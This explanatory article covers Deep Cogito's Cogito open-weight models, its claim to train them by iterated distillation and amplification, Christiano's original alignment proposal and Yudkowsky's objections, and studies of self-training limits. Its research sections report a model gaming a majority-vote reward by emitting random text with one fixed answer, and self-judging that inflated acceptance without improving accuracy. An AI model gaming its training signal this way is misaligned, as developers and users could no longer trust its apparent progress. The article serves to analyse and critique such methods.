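# Deep Cogito's Cogito models: open-weight hybrid reasoners and the claim of training by iterated distillation and amplification

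## The company and the models it released

Deep Cogito is a San Francisco company that develops large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2025 it released ten models under the name Cogito, ranging from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. (Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.) Anyone can download the models. Deep Cogito made all ten by further training models from Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek. It calls its training method iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA, a term from research on AI alignment. In the post that launched the first models, *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), the company presented IDA as a path to "general superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human ability in all areas.

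### Founders and funding

Drishan Arora and Dhruv Malhotra founded Deep Cogito in 2024. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Arora had been a senior software engineer at Google and Malhotra a product manager at Google DeepMind. The article cites TechCrunch for a founding date of June. By then the two had spent some months in a founder fellowship at South Park Commons, an early investor in the company.

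In *Why We Backed Deep Cogito* (2026), Aditya Agarwal of South Park Commons writes that the founders applied with an idea for a search company. After joining, Arora told him that he instead wanted to take models other companies had pretrained and released, and improve them with further training until Meta's Llama 3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4. About three months later, Meta released Llama 3.1 and Google released Gemma 2, which Agarwal says made the approach obsolete. Arora continued his work with the newer models.

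Sources differ on the second founder's surname. South Park Commons' *Deep Cogito* listing gives Malhotra, while SiliconANGLE's *Deep Cogito raises $43M to develop self-improving AI models* (2026) gives Malrana. These are almost certainly the same person, because an account under the name Dhruv Malrana on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the Cogito models, upvoted the first release within about a day of its appearing in April 2025.

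VentureBeat reported that Benchmark, a venture capital firm, led a $13 million seed round that closed in November 2024, and that its partner Eric Vishria joined Deep Cogito's board. On 26 August 2026, Deep Cogito announced a $43 million Series A round led by TQ Ventures, which brought its outside funding to more than $56 million. According to SiliconANGLE, the company makes money from a platform that businesses use to develop custom models from their own data. Zscaler, a cybersecurity company, is both a customer and an investor.

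### Base models and releases

Developers make language models in two stages, and Arora's plan depends on separating them. In the first, pretraining, the developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model can continue a text but has not yet learned to follow instructions. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the base model into a useful assistant or reasoner. Deep Cogito post-trains other companies' base models.

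Those base models come in two architectures. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many specialised subnetworks, called "experts", and routes each token to a few of them. Deep Cogito built its two largest models on the base version of V3, an MoE model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. Deep Cogito's 405-billion-parameter dense model is smaller in total but uses about eleven times as many parameters per token.

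| Release | Date | Size | Architecture | Base model | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 preview | 8 April 2025 | 3B | Dense | Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | Llama 3.2 |
| v1 preview | 8 April 2025 | 8B | Dense | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | Llama 3.1 |
| v1 preview | 8 April 2025 | 14B | Dense | Qwen2.5 14B (Alibaba) | Apache 2.0 |
| v1 preview | 8 April 2025 | 32B | Dense | Qwen, 32B (Alibaba) | Apache 2.0 |
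| v1 preview | 8 April 2025 | 70B | Dense | Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | Llama 3.1 or 3.3 (see below) |
| v2 preview | 31 July 2025 | 70B | Dense | Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | Llama 3.1 |
| v2 preview | 31 July 2025 | 109B | MoE | Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | Llama 4 |
| v2 preview | 31 July 2025 | 405B | Dense | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Llama 3.1 |
| v2 preview | 31 July 2025 | 671B | MoE | DeepSeek-V3-Base | MIT |
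| v2.1 | 19 November 2025 | 671B | MoE | DeepSeek-V3-Base | MIT |

Model cards, the documentation that developers publish alongside the weights, are a more reliable source on the base models than press reports. VentureBeat wrote that Deep Cogito trained its first series on Llama 3.2, which is true only of the 3B model. The card for *cogito-v1-preview-qwen-14B*, for instance, lists Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B as the base.

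The model cards also contain small errors. The 70B card in Deep Cogito's first series, *Cogito v1 preview*, lists the licence as Llama 3.1 in the licence field but as Llama 3.3 in the licence paragraph at the bottom. The field is probably right, since the base model is Llama 3.1.

There is similar confusion about which base model v2.1 used. In *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025), Deep Cogito wrote that it had started from a DeepSeek base model "from November 2024". In *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company" is a finetuned Deepseek*, The Decoder noted that DeepSeek-V3-Base came out in December and guessed that the company meant R1-Lite instead. But Deep Cogito's model card for *Cogito v2.1* lists DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the month looks like a simple mistake.

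At the April launch, the company promised larger models and improved versions of all five existing sizes. It released larger models, but of the original five sizes, only the 70B got a successor. According to SiliconANGLE, v2.1 was still the newest Cogito model as of late August 2026, though the company plans to spend some of its new funding on further open releases. Some older models are dropping out of commercial use. OpenRouter is a marketplace for access to models, and its *Cogito V2 Preview Llama 109B* page shows that no provider there has offered the 109B model since 10 February 2026. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the hardware to run them can still use it.

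### Switching between answering and reasoning

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing, called a reasoning chain, before it gives a final answer. Developers measure the chain's length in tokens, and a longer chain makes the answer slower and more expensive. Every Cogito model is a hybrid reasoning model, so the user can choose whether it answers directly or writes a reasoning chain first. Deep Cogito compared this to Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model that offers the same choice.

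By default the v1 models answer directly. The card for Deep Cogito's *cogito-v1-preview-llama-3B* gives two ways to turn reasoning on:

- The user puts the sentence "Enable deep thinking subroutine." at the start of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Any other instructions go after it.
- The user sets `enable_thinking=True` in the chat template, the piece of code that converts a conversation into the single string of text that the model receives.

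Either way, only the input changes. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, and post-training has taught the model to respond differently to each kind of input. For the 3B model, the company also suggests a penalty on repeated text when reasoning is on, apparently because the smallest model tends to repeat itself when it writes at length.

The v2 models keep the `enable_thinking` setting and the system prompt, but when reasoning is on, the reply now begins with a marker that opens the reasoning text, and the model continues from there. The template inserts the marker automatically, but a user who relies on the system prompt has to add it by hand. On the 405B model card, *Cogito v2 preview*, Deep Cogito says that hybrid models can be "brittle" in fewer than 0.1% of cases, and that the marker ensures that the model reasons when asked.

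In an example from Deep Cogito, the system prompt limits v2.1 to one or two words, and the user asks who created it. With reasoning off, the model outputs "Deep Cogito". With reasoning on, it first produces two short paragraphs identifying its maker, noting the word limit and checking that the name is two words long, then gives the same answer. On a question this easy, reasoning only adds tokens, which is a practical reason to let users choose whether to turn it on.

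### What "open source" means here

Deep Cogito describes its models as open source and has promised that all future ones will be too. "Open-weight" is more exact, because that term only requires that anyone can download a model's trained parameters, and Deep Cogito has not published the data and code behind them.

The European Open Source AI Index's *Cogito* (2026) gives the clearest inventory of what was released with v2.1. The Index, a database that records which parts of a model its developer has released, found the final weights and DeepSeek's base weights available for download, but no post-training data. The company's public code repository for v2 contains no training code. The Index also found no scientific paper or account of the hardware, and it judged the model card to consist mainly of usage instructions. DeepSeek has not documented the base model's pretraining text either, beyond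 stating that it used 14.8 trillion tokens of Chinese and English.

The Index entry misidentifies Deep Cogito as "Snowflake, an AI platform provider", a different company, and dates the release to October 2025 instead of November. Its finding on data can still be checked against Deep Cogito's Hugging Face page, which shows no public datasets.

The licence terms for the weights depend on the base model. The models built on DeepSeek and Qwen are covered by the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, standard open-source licences that allow nearly any use. The models built on Llama are covered by Meta's own licences, which carry conditions. TechRound reported that companies may use all the v1 models in paid products free of charge for up to 700 million users a month, but that limit comes from Meta's terms and does not apply to the two v1 models built on Qwen. Few companies have anywhere near 700 million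 users, and for most people the licence will matter less than the hardware. The v2.1 weights take up about 1.3 terabytes, and running them in full requires at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors or sixteen H200s. The 8B model needs roughly 16 gigabytes at the same numerical precision, which a good desktop computer can handle.

The open weights let outsiders run, test and modify the models, but outsiders cannot repeat the training or check from the data and code that it worked as the company describes.

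### Development time and cost

To show that its approach takes little time and money, Deep Cogito has reported that a small team developed the v1 models in about 75 days. In *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025), the company put the cost of training "all 8 Cogito models" at under $3.5 million. It had released nine models by then, but in eight sizes, since both series include a 70B model. The figure includes the cost of producing synthetic and human-made training data and running over a thousand training experiments. It predates v2.1, so it excludes that model's cost.

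The total is believable. It is about a quarter of the seed round, and even if the company spent all of it on experiments, a thousand of them would have averaged less than $3,500 each, so most must have been small. The company also wrote that it had not yet used as much computation on the models as is usual for post-training. But it has published no breakdown, and its description of "all costs" does not mention salaries. The founders also had earlier experience to draw on when the 75 days began. They had been at work since the spring of 2024 and, by Agarwal's account, had trained earlier models and obtained strong test results before the first public release.

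The larger omission from the $3.5 million is the cost of pretraining. VentureBeat compared that figure with the $100 million or more that some of OpenAI's leading models reportedly cost. But OpenAI pretrains its own models, while Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had paid to pretrain the ones Deep Cogito used. A fair comparison would be with what other companies spend on post-training alone.

The 109B model gives an idea of how much a base model can bring with it. Deep Cogito showed it comparing photographs of a duck and a lion, with a reasoning chain that went through the animals, their surroundings and the mood of each picture. The company had used no images at all in its training. The base model could already process pictures, and the habit of reasoning before answering, learned from text, carried over to them. (Deep Cogito did not test this ability on any visual benchmark.)

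Agarwal, an investor in Deep Cogito, writes that people who hear the $3.5 million figure tend to say either that it cannot be true or that the models are "just a fine-tune", a light adjustment of someone else's work. He rejects the second description, saying that the company continued pretraining Llama before doing any alignment work. He compares this to a software company developing its own version of an open-source project. Deep Cogito itself claimed less for v2.1, writing that it had forked DeepSeek's base model and run post-training in-house. Without the data or the training code, outsiders cannot tell how much continued pretraining the company did.

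## Christiano's proposal and Deep Cogito's version of it

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, first proposed iterated distillation and amplification as a way to train AI systems that become much more capable than people while staying aligned. He calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what the people it works for want.

### The scheme step by step

Training needs a signal that scores or corrects the system's behaviour. A program can check who won a game of Go, and a person can supply the right labels for photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither method works, such as designing a city's transit system. A person cannot reliably judge such a design by inspecting it, and its effects take about ten years to appear. Developers could train on something easier to measure, such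 as user satisfaction, but a system optimised hard enough for satisfaction scores may learn to manipulate users into giving high ones.

Training a system to imitate people avoids much of this risk, but it also limits the system to roughly what people can do. Christiano's way around the limit was to give the human help. In his scheme the human is the overseer, meaning the person or model whose demonstrations or judgments supply the training signal. One cycle goes like this:

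1. The overseer takes a hard question and thinks of a smaller question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the current model answers the smaller question. The overseer asks more of them, each to a separate copy, choosing each one in light of the answers so far.
3. The overseer combines the results into an answer to the original question.
4. The developers train the model to give that final answer directly, without the smaller questions.
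5. Copies of the improved model become the assistants for the next cycle.

The first three steps are amplification and the fourth is distillation. At the start the model answers at random, so it can only learn from questions that the human can answer alone. Once it has learned those, the human can use it to answer slightly harder ones. If the human consults two copies per question and imitation is perfect, the model can do the work of one person after the first cycle, three after the second and seven after the third, or 2ⁿ − 1 after *n* cycles. The real numbers would be lower because each round of imitation loses something.

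For the transit system, the overseer might ask separately about costs, usefulness and risks, and the assistants could break these into smaller questions of their own. The overseer then has to decide how much disruption a faster route is worth. Christiano and his co-authors hoped that the model would pick up such value judgments as it learned the task, so that nobody would have to write them down as a formula. Dividing the question does not have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from.

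The hope for alignment rests on induction. If the first model is aligned, and amplification and distillation always preserve alignment, then every later model is aligned too. Christiano added that the amplified system must be smart enough to oversee the model it is training. He did not claim to have met these conditions, and he expected nearly all of the difficulty to be in one of the two steps.

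### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five small algorithmic problems. In one, a rule shuffles 64 items, and the model had to work out where an item ends up after the rule is applied *k* times, for *k* up to 63. To answer for *k* = 12, the overseer asked the model where the item would be after six steps, then where an item starting from that position would be after six more. The model learned to answer questions about two or three steps first, because they needed only single-step lookups. The overseer could then use those answers for questions about four to seven steps, and so on. The other problems included finding the shortest path between two points in a network and working out the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables.

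A hand-written algorithm served as the overseer instead of a human, and a second neural network learned to imitate the algorithm so that the researchers could query it less often. They gave the model no external reward and no correct answers to the full questions.

The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers, though it needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. But ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers, while iterated amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls, depending on the task, to the hand-written algorithm that showed the model how to divide a problem.

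This was good evidence that the loop can be stable even though the model's training target changes as the model improves. It did not test alignment, since the problems had exact answers and involved no value judgments. The researchers also said that it did not show whether people can divide up interesting real-world tasks. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei called the work preliminary and expected later versions to include human feedback.

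### AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration

Christiano had earlier explained the idea in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) by comparing it with AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. The program trains a neural network to predict both which move it will eventually choose and who will win. Before each move, it uses these predictions to guide 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, a method of exploring possible continuations. The search finds better moves than the network's first guess, so training the network to predict the search's choice improves the guess and makes the next search stronger. Tree search is the amplification, and training the network on its results is the distillation.

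Christiano wrote that using tree search to achieve a simple goal in the real world "wouldn't preserve alignment", but did not say why. A commenter explained that tree search maximises whatever goal the programmer specifies, so if that goal is even slightly wrong, a strong enough search will find ways to satisfy it that nobody wanted. Go does not have this problem because its rules define winning exactly. For other tasks, Christiano suggested letting the model "think longer", for instance by breaking a question into pieces. He thought this might make a model smarter and more aligned if it was already close to aligned.

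Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed a similar loop for the board game Hex and named it expert iteration. A slow tree search, the "expert", finds good moves, and a fast neural network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate them. The apprentice then guides the expert's next search. In one test, a search guided by a trained apprentice won 97% of its games against the same search without one. Consulting the network halved the search's speed, but doubling the amount of unguided search instead gave a win rate of only 56%.

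Christiano and his co-authors acknowledged that iterated amplification was very similar to expert iteration. The key difference they named was that it has no external objective, such as winning a game, to guide the search. Its objective exists only in how the human divides questions and combines answers, which is why they wanted a human in the loop.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, argued that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's example of a person in a room who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, so that the room as a whole gives sensible replies in Chinese. Similarly, thousands of well-meaning assistants, each working on a fragment, could carry out a plan that none of them understands, and their good intentions would not influence it. Yudkowsky asked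 how assistants who work for a single day, long enough to learn algebra, could invent an advanced optimisation method that depends on calculus. He suspected that they could do it only by mechanically running a process they did not understand.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that aligned parts are enough to make the whole system aligned. In his view, particular optimisation pressures cause misalignment. He planned to start with weak agents that were free of harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that made them more capable without introducing it, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could still carry out harmful optimisation together. He thought the real disagreement was over how far difficult thinking can be divided up, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

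This answers the objection logically, but the plan still depended on an assumption that nobody had tested. The 2018 experiments could not test it because a short hand-written algorithm could divide each problem.

Yudkowsky also doubted that distillation would preserve alignment. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person, but an imperfect one might not be, and training only corrects faults that the overseer can detect. An overseer can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, for example, but would find it much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic. He hoped instead to give a smarter overseer insight into the model's internal workings and to develop ways to find situations in which the model would behave badly, though he described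 both as hard problems.

### Deep Cogito's training recipes

Deep Cogito uses the same two-step loop with a different kind of amplification. For v1, the company described amplification as using "subroutines" that usually take more computation. Its examples, given in a footnote, were chain of thought (reasoning step by step before answering), checking answers, and sampling several responses. The company then trained the model on the results, so that the next round of reasoning would start from a better model. For a mathematics problem, this could mean generating a dozen solutions, keeping one that passes a check, and training the model to produce it. The company has not given a worked example of its own.

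Deep Cogito said it had not trained the v1 models to write very long reasoning chains because most users do not want to wait for them and shorter chains are easier to distill back into the model.

Deep Cogito used two recipes for v2. It trained the 70B, 109B and 405B models mainly to give better direct answers, by distilling the benefits of reasoning into the weights so that a model could guess where its reasoning would lead without writing it out. Other researchers had found this difficult. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024) reported training models to answer directly as well as they did with several more elaborate prompting techniques, but the method failed for chain of thought, according to The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models fails*. Deep Cogito noted that ordinary distillation from a teacher model does not help here if it leaves out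 the reasoning chains. It said it had used a different approach but did not describe it.

Some independent evidence suggests this is possible. *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation*, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, reports that large reasoning models can absorb their own reasoning and solve hard problems with almost as little computation as a model that answers directly. Ordinary language models could not do this, and their performance collapsed when they had to rely on their own reasoning. The result makes Deep Cogito's account more plausible but does not show what the company did.

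For the 671B model, Deep Cogito wanted to improve both the direct answers and the reasoning. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding only a correct final answer, so a model can earn full reward even when its reasoning chain is long and wandering. Deep Cogito added a training signal on the chain to discourage this. In the v2.1 announcement, it called the method process supervision, the usual name for training that scores the reasoning steps as well as the final answer.

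Who or what scores the steps is unclear. SiliconANGLE reported that the company also uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and adjusts to feedback, and that a second neural network provides the feedback. OpenRouter's *Cogito v2.1 671B* (2025) describes the training as "self play with reinforcement learning". Self-play makes sense in Go because a program can play both sides and the rules decide the winner. Nobody has explained what would count as winning in creative writing, which the OpenRouter page lists among the model's strengths.

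These descriptions can still fit the two-step loop. Christiano and his co-authors had suggested that the amplified system could supply a reward for reinforcement learning instead of answers to copy. Deep Cogito does not mention IDA in the v2.1 announcement but still lists it as the training method on the model card.

### Where the two versions differ

| | Christiano's scheme | Deep Cogito's version |
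|---|---|---|
| Who amplifies | A human, directing copies of the model | The model, by reasoning at length or answering several times |
| What picks the better answer | The human's judgment in dividing questions and combining answers | Answer checking in v1 and scores for reasoning steps in the 671B models; the company does not say what does the checking or scoring |
| What the cycle should preserve | Alignment with the overseer | Nothing stated |
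| What the developers have published | The algorithm, network design, settings and results on toy problems | The weights and brief descriptions of the method |

People have some part in Deep Cogito's training, since its published costs include human-made data. But the company has not said whether it uses that data to show the model good answers, to train a network that scores answers, or for something else.

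The second row of the table matters most outside mathematics and coding. In those two fields a program can often check an answer, which gives the loop an external objective like the one in Hex. Deep Cogito says it uses IDA in all domains, but most questions have no such check. Yudkowsky had raised a similar problem with Christiano's scheme. He imagined a network that plays Go somewhat better when it runs for longer, and that learns only by imitating its own longer runs. Without an outside score, the network's own evaluations would be the only evidence of whether it had improved. Christiano replied that humans who keep thinking would eventually reach good enough answers. Deep Cogito would need to make a similar case for its models, or name the outside signal it uses.

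It is also unclear how much iteration took place. VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models* reports that Arora described the plan as "hill climbing", with each model becoming a stepping stone to the next. Yet Deep Cogito started v2.1 from DeepSeek's base model again, not from v2's weights. It may still have iterated by carrying data forward. In the basic form of expert iteration, Anthony and colleagues trained each new apprentice from scratch, using data from an expert that the previous apprentice had helped to improve. Deep Cogito has not said whether it reused data this way or how many cycles any of its models went through.

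### Whether the names fit

"Iterated distillation and amplification" is a defensible name for what Deep Cogito describes. Christiano called it a very general framework for any algorithm that combines a step that makes an agent more capable with a step that trains an efficient agent from a strong expert. He did not consider the human essential, and he expected developers to arrive at training of this form even without reading his work. He counted AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration as examples. Having a model reason for longer and then training it on the results also resembles the "think longer" amplification he suggested in 2017. SiliconANGLE overstates Deep Cogito's originality when it calls IDA an internally developed technique, although the particular recipes may well be the company's own.

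The name "iterated distillation and amplification" can mislead, because most readers who recognise it will think of Christiano's alignment proposal. The method Deep Cogito describes is closer to expert iteration, with written reasoning in place of tree search. It has no overseer who divides up questions, and the company does not argue that either amplification or distillation preserves the model's aims.

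Calling IDA an "alignment strategy" is harder to defend. Deep Cogito has used the phrase on its model cards since v1, and OpenRouter's *Cogito V2 Preview Deepseek 671B* describes IDA as "designed to scale alignment with general intelligence". The company applies the phrase to superintelligence, where alignment usually means keeping a system's aims in line with what people want even when they can no longer check its work. Developers sometimes use "alignment" more loosely, for any training that makes a model helpful and good at following instructions. Deep Cogito may have meant that, since it compared IDA with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for that purpose.

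In the v2 announcement, Deep Cogito accepted that developers will need reliable ways to supervise systems much smarter than humans, but it did not propose one. The benefits it reported for its method were better answers, shorter reasoning and lower cost. On that evidence, Deep Cogito's version of IDA is a method for making models more capable, and "self-improvement strategy" would be a more accurate label.

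## The argument that this training leads to superintelligence

Deep Cogito made its case for superintelligence in the posts that launched v1 and v2. It comes down to four premises:

1. Game-playing systems became superhuman by combining search with training on what the search found.
2. The people or larger models that supply a language model's training signal limit how capable it can become.
3. IDA provides a training signal without that limit.
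4. Repeating IDA with more computation can therefore take a model past human ability.

On this basis, Deep Cogito called building superintelligence "fundamentally a tractable machine learning problem". It planned to develop a training recipe that allows "unbounded" improvement and then run it with more computation.

### What Go provides and language does not

Deep Cogito names chess, Go and poker as games that AI systems mastered this way. AlphaGo Zero did, but it also had the rules of Go, which determine who won each game. If the network came to favour bad moves, it lost, and training corrected it. The rules identify the winner correctly even when the program plays better than any human. Deep Cogito doesn't mention this check and lists only two ingredients, advanced reasoning and iterative self-improvement.

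Deep Cogito acknowledged that language models reason in a less structured way than game programs search. A bigger difference is that no rule decides whether a summary is good or a legal argument is persuasive, the way the rules of a game decide who won. The company says it uses IDA in all domains, but it does not explain what takes the place of such a rule in these cases.

### How far teachers limit a model

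Deep Cogito argued that small models inherit the limits of the larger models they learn from, and that the largest models inherit the limits of the people who prepare their data. This is roughly right for training by imitation, but less so for training that scores a model's own attempts, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a theorem that takes a mathematician years to prove. Software such as Lean can check the proof in seconds. A model that learns from such checks can go beyond what its developers could prove themselves.

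As evidence for IDA, Deep Cogito reported that its v1 70B model outperformed Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which the company says learned from a 405B model. But this compares two student models. To show that IDA removes the limit, a Cogito model would have to outperform whatever supplied its own training signal, which Deep Cogito has not disclosed.

### A toy example

The following illustration uses invented numbers, not Cogito data. A model answers yes-or-no questions. For each question it produces five independent answers, and the developers train it to give the majority answer directly. If each answer is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

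10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

Assuming that the model learns the majority answer's accuracy perfectly, three rounds go like this:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question the model usually gets right | 60% | 68% | 81% | 95% |
| A question the model usually gets wrong | 40% | 32% | 19% | 5% |
| Average, if 60 questions in 100 are of the kind it usually gets right | 52% | 54% | 56% | 59% |

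The loop strengthens whatever answer the model already favours. Average accuracy rises in every round, but this is not open-ended self-improvement, because it can never pass 60%, the share of questions on which the model favoured the correct answer at the start. Going higher would require some other way to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

### Experiments on self-training in mathematics

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran a similar loop on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and training rewarded the ones that agreed with the most common final answer. Accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at about double the original model's. Early in training, the model improved about as fast as one that learned from the correct answers.

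On a set of about 17,000 competition problems, though, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. This earns a perfect reward, because identical answers always agree. The researchers could avoid the collapse by stopping early, but they used a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop.

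He and colleagues proved a general version of the toy result. If the most common answer to a question never changes during training, and each step makes it more likely, the model ends up giving that answer every time. They also trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence instead of agreement. Its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, it became more confident in the answer it had started with.

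The toy example treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one question changes its answers to others. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that this can correct wrong majority answers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on majority votes and tested it on 134 hard problems not used in training. The majority answer was wrong on 66 of them before training, and right on 13 of those 66 after 20 training steps.

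Their explanation is that a model's mistakes on different questions tend to push its weights in unrelated directions and cancel out, while the correct answers push in a shared direction. To test this, they calculated how training would change the weights if they mislabelled some of the answers. Mislabelling about 30% at random left the direction of the change intact. Mislabelling the same share by a common rule, based on the length of the answer, produced a change that pointed more than 90 degrees away from the correct one. Self-training should therefore work best when a model's errors are unrelated, and fail when they have a common cause, such as a widespread misconception.

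Training on correct answers still helped much more than majority-vote training. On the full test of 500 problems, it raised the accuracy of the model's majority answer from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority-vote training.

*Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) may describe the closest public counterpart to Deep Cogito's loop, and it cites Christiano's 2018 paper as a forerunner. The model solves a problem, then solves it again with its previous solution in view. Training teaches it to get the benefit of that revision on its first attempt, without being given any correct answers. Across five mathematics competitions, three models of up to 8 billion parameters gained an average of 5.8 percentage points. With ten revisions at the time of answering, the gain was 13.9 points.

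These results are encouraging for the company's argument, but they also point to a limit. In one competition of 30 problems, the original 4B model's majority answer was wrong on six. Training corrected two of them, but the number of correct majority answers stayed at 24, so two that had been right must have become wrong.

Wu and colleagues also calculated where repeated revision stops helping. If each revision fixes a fraction *f* of wrong answers and spoils a fraction *b* of right ones, accuracy settles at *f*/(*f* + *b*). For the 4B model, these fractions were about 4% and 2%, which gives a ceiling of roughly two-thirds. Under idealised assumptions, they proved that training moves the model's first attempt towards the accuracy the original model would reach by revising forever. This is a large but limited improvement for a model that starts at 54%.

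### Questions without a checkable answer

Majority voting works only when answers can match, and two good essays almost never do. A developer could instead ask the model to judge its own work. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tried this on school mathematics, where the model's judgments could be checked. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote answers, judged them without seeing the correct ones, and trained on its own judgments. Zhou made it answer without written reasoning to keep its accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers the model accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

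The gap was much smaller, about nine points, when the model could reason and was right most of the time. Self-judging was therefore least reliable where the model was usually wrong. To surpass human ability, a system would have to learn from questions it usually gets wrong, and people would be less able to catch its mistakes.

Zhou found that making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted to about 1%. When the judge was just told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72% of the wrong ones. The remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem and the two answers can match exactly, so it does not work for essays.

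There is less research on open-ended tasks. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) tests R-Zero, in which one copy of a model sets problems and another solves them. On summarisation, R-Zero's two trained models won 51.9% and 51.5% of comparisons with their untrained versions. The untrained versions scored almost 52% against themselves, so the training made no visible difference. The paper's solution is to turn open-ended tasks into ones with a checkable outcome, which restores something like the rule that decides who wins in Go.

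Another option is to add some human supervision. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, added a small amount of human-labelled data to R-Zero's method, equal to 5% of a set of 232,000 examples. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 49.9 points on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning before training, 53.7 after R-Zero and 56.7 with the human data. Deep Cogito also pays for human-made data, and something similar may help its method in domains without automatic checks. But people would still supply part of the training signal, so the company would need to show that human limits no longer constrained the model.

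### Whether more computation is enough

Even if IDA did remove the overseer's limit, repeating it might not lead past human ability, because the gains could shrink each round. A model that gains 10 points in the first round, 5 in the second, 2.5 in the third and so on would keep improving but never gain more than 20 points in total. Self-training can also make a model worse. He et al. combined the settings that had made majority-vote training most stable, and the training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

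They were more optimistic about outside checks, since a compiler stays just as reliable when the model writing the code gets better. They also found that a model could usefully check its own answers to an arithmetic puzzle in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It kept getting better at the puzzle during training, apparently because checking a sum is much easier than finding one. The company's argument is therefore most plausible for programming and formal mathematics, where success could produce superhuman ability, but Deep Cogito's stated goal is *general* superintelligence.

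In April 2025, Deep Cogito placed itself at the "early stages of this scaling curve". It described its v2 models, which it trained with less computation than usual, as a "strong proof of concept". The fact that the Cogito models are not superhuman therefore does not refute the argument, but the models also cannot show what would happen with much more computation. The company has not published the measurements that would show whether the curve keeps rising.

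### The missing evidence

A fairly simple experiment would test whether its overseers limit IDA's training signal. The company would start from one base model, run several rounds of IDA, and give the model the same tests after each round. It would show that no stronger model had written the training data or scored the answers. It would also compare the final model with one trained with the same total computation but without the repeated cycle, because extra training often helps by itself.

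Wu and colleagues ran part of such a test. They compared a model that learned from new solutions it produced as it improved with one that learned only from the original model's solutions. On the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the first scored 72.5% on its first attempt and the second 70.8%. After ten revisions the difference was larger, at 83.3% against 74.4%. This is evidence that repeating the cycle helped, at least for a 4-billion-parameter model in mathematics.

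Deep Cogito has not published results for individual rounds of training. In the v1 post, it wrote that "initial experiments" showed systematic improvement, but its benchmarks compare finished models with those of other companies. The closest it comes to a series of results is the v1 and v2 versions of the 70B model, which share a Llama base. The company has not said how much computation or what data went into each, so a better score for v2 could have several causes.

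Outsiders cannot rule out a stronger teacher either, because the company has not said which models generated its synthetic data. The shorter reasoning chains that Deep Cogito reports would not settle the question, because a model could reach its answers faster without being able to answer anything its teachers could not.

### From superintelligence to custom models

In April 2025, Deep Cogito introduced itself with the sentence "we are building general superintelligence", and it repeated the goal in its July post. In its November announcement of v2.1, the company promoted the model as "the best open-weight LLM by a US company" and emphasised its low token use and a free chat website, but did not mention superintelligence or IDA.

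The company's August 2026 funding release went further, calling Deep Cogito a post-training lab, naming IDA as one research direction and describing custom models for firms such as Zscaler. But in June 2026 the company's Hugging Face page still included the sentence about building general superintelligence, and in August SiliconANGLE reported that the company wanted to develop models that can improve themselves autonomously.

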